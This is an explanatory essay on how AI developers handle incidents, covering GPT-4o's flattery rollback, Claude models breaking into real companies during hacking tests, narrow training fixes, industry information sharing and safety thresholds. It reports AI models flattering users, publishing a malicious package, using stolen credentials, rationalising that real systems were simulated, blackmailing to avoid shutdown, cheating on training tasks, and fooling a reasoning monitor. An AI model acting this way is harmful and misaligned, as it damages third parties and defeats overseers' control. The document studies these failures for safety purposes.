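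OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from users' reactions and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery of users, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so each extra day would have exposed many people to the flattery.

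The suspected cause of the flattery was the model's training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The same preference may have biased the trial before release, because users who enjoy flattery will also rate a flattering model highly. Adding more people to the trial would not have removed this bias, and would have made the wrong result look more certain.

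OpenAI announced that it would add tests for flattery to its release process. It would also block releases over behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. Volunteers would try some updates before their general release. These changes apply to later updates as well as the bad one, because they alter how OpenAI decides what to release.

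Of the six parts, the account covers cause and change well. It names no owners, sets no deadlines beyond a promise to move quickly, and gives no score that a model must reach on the new tests. OpenAI may have decided these internally. The rule about testers' judgement will be the hardest to check from outside, because it matters only when a manager wants to release a model and the numbers support release.

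### Claude's attacks on real companies

The second case began with OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the following day it had found three incidents, in which the models had broken into three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations before it published the report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

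All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude had to find text hidden on a fictional company's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In one test, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, and Mythos 5 used that firm's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

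In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the attack and edited what it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and was willing to risk harm to finish a task.

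The revision showed that the model's behaviour also needed fixing. A company that had closed the case in July would only have sealed the test environment. Anthropic also found that its first search had missed some records. In August, staff assembling material for METR found a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes:

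- Software now watches the company's hacking tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the software blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person.
- Outside testers who run models without the usual safeguards must check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and that the task has a solution.
- Instructions must tell the model what it may not do. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access", which was false in these tests and gave the model a reason to think that real websites were fake.

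Anthropic also published checks on whether the changes work, which OpenAI's account of GPT-4o lacks. It built a simulated version of the test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still a high rate. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

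The new live monitors reliably caught the recorded behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was fake. A company that had tested only the live monitors would not have found this weakness.

Anthropic found no single root cause. It writes that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known faults can be. This revises its risk estimate, though it has not yet quantified the change.

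### When the repair fits only the reported case

The simplest response to a bad answer is to train the model on that case until it gives a good one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of training also improves behaviour in other cases. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in invented dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on prompts very similar to the test reduced the blackmail considerably but did not improve the models' results in a separate audit of their behaviour, so anyone relying on the original test alone would have thought the problem was fixed.

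Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, carried over better, although this material looked less like the test. The researchers also found that showing a model good behaviour was often not enough, and that teaching it to explain why one action was better than another helped. These results come from one company's models and concern ethical conduct, so they may not apply to errors of arithmetic. But if the pharmacy's developer trains the chatbot on the questions from those 400 parents and then tests it on them, the chatbot could similarly do well on the test and still get other questions wrong.

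Repairs to procedures have the same problem. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one online and used it. Nobody processed the applications, so the harm was slight. As in the hacking tests, the model could not reach its intended target and looked for another on the open internet. Some of the applications date from August, after Anthropic had published its first account of the break-ins and while it was tightening its hacking tests. Its rule about checking that a task can be completed would have been just as useful for form-filling tasks.

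Developers may have to change how they train models to remove a cause that incidents share. Anthropic suspects that a disproportionate share of bad behaviour comes from training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, or can't pass without cheating. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Both the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. Axios reports that an agent in OpenAI's training also exploited a flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and received a reward for succeeding.

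This is evidence that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but it does not establish that flawed training caused these incidents. Anthropic found biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 in its training records, but the rate did not rise as training went on, as one would expect it to if the tasks were directly rewarding such reasoning.

Developers can also find a flawed training task and fail to remove it. During a month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training tasks for faults and reinstated them only after repair. In some other cases, its automated monitors flagged a faulty task but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warning, so the model kept training on it. The company is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

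### What one company's failure taught the others

Anthropic's search is the clearest example of one AI developer learning from another's incident. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, which found four break-ins. The oldest had by then gone unnoticed for six months. Anthropic then urged other developers to run similar searches.

Their disclosures came more slowly. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, after the news site The Information had reported it (Fortune, 2026). Irregular had again left the internet connection open by mistake. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, in which an agent found a way out through an unknown flaw. Anyone copying the remedy of checking the settings should therefore expect it to prevent incidents like Meta's but not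 ones like OpenAI's.

Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public log of such cases, reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Google knew about the incidents by July but disclosed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. The company said that they did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. The fact that the model stopped by itself is useful to other developers, but they could not learn from it until Google disclosed the incidents. OpenAI has also reported an incident in Irregular's tests, so faults at one supplier affected four developers.

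Even a public warning does not reach everyone in time. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute began a hacking test with the models' usual safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately allowed. The institute found 19 instances of unauthorised action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented a second user to vouch for the code.

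Developers do have a private channel. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards
- threats, such as groups trying to break into a model or manipulate it
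- dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks

Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving tests or planning incident response. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of prompts and safety protocols, which supported safety improvements. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvements were.

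The narrow scope probably helps companies speak freely, but it leaves out ordinary failures. A misplaced decimal point is neither an attack nor a dangerous capability, so another developer would be unlikely to hear about it this way. The break-ins fit better, because the agreement covers offensive hacking and models acting autonomously, and all four developers that used Irregular belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Whether they warned one another through the agreement is not public. The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from legal reporting, because companies would share less if doing so could trigger a duty to report. That concern is fair, but the separation means six competitors could know about a failure before any government does.

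Governments have started to build their own channels. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said after Anthropic's October disclosure that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing lessons from serious incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

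The industry may learn nothing from an incident even when a company reports it to a government. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further than the law requires. It runs for at least eight weeks and lets METR read records from outside the dates of the incidents, whereas OpenAI limited its investigators to a window of 18 days.

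### Incidents and safety thresholds

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out the levels of capability or risk at which they will add safeguards or hold back a model. If an incident reveals a larger danger than expected, developers should take it into account when they review those levels.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice and California's SB 53 allow developers to change a threshold after an incident but don't require it. Under the Code, a developer should reassess its framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. This includes incidents involving other companies' similar models, so the Hugging Face breach could have been grounds for a review at Anthropic or Google as well as at OpenAI. SB 53 requires large developers to explain what would lead them to update their frameworks and to publish a justification for any material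 change.

No frontier developer appears to have cited an incident as the reason for changing a published threshold. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, before the summer's disclosures. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, gives different reasons. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, and the author thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The new version moves towards outside review and adds regular risk reports, which at least give Anthropic a regular place to revise an estimate after an incident.

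Companies have changed their practices faster than the frameworks have changed. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had paused its hacking tests and some of its training, and that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These steps probably did more for safety that summer than a reworded framework would have. But a decision by managers to pause during a crisis doesn't commit anyone to pausing the next time.

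Leaving the thresholds alone may be reasonable, since many of them concern what a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon, and the break-ins did not change that. But the break-ins did undermine the tests' assumption that a model without its safeguards is safe to run as long as the environment is sealed. Developers could also set a threshold for escape attempts, since they run these tests themselves and can log every attempt. A framework could state how many attempts per thousand runs would halt all testing until someone outside the team had examined the cause.
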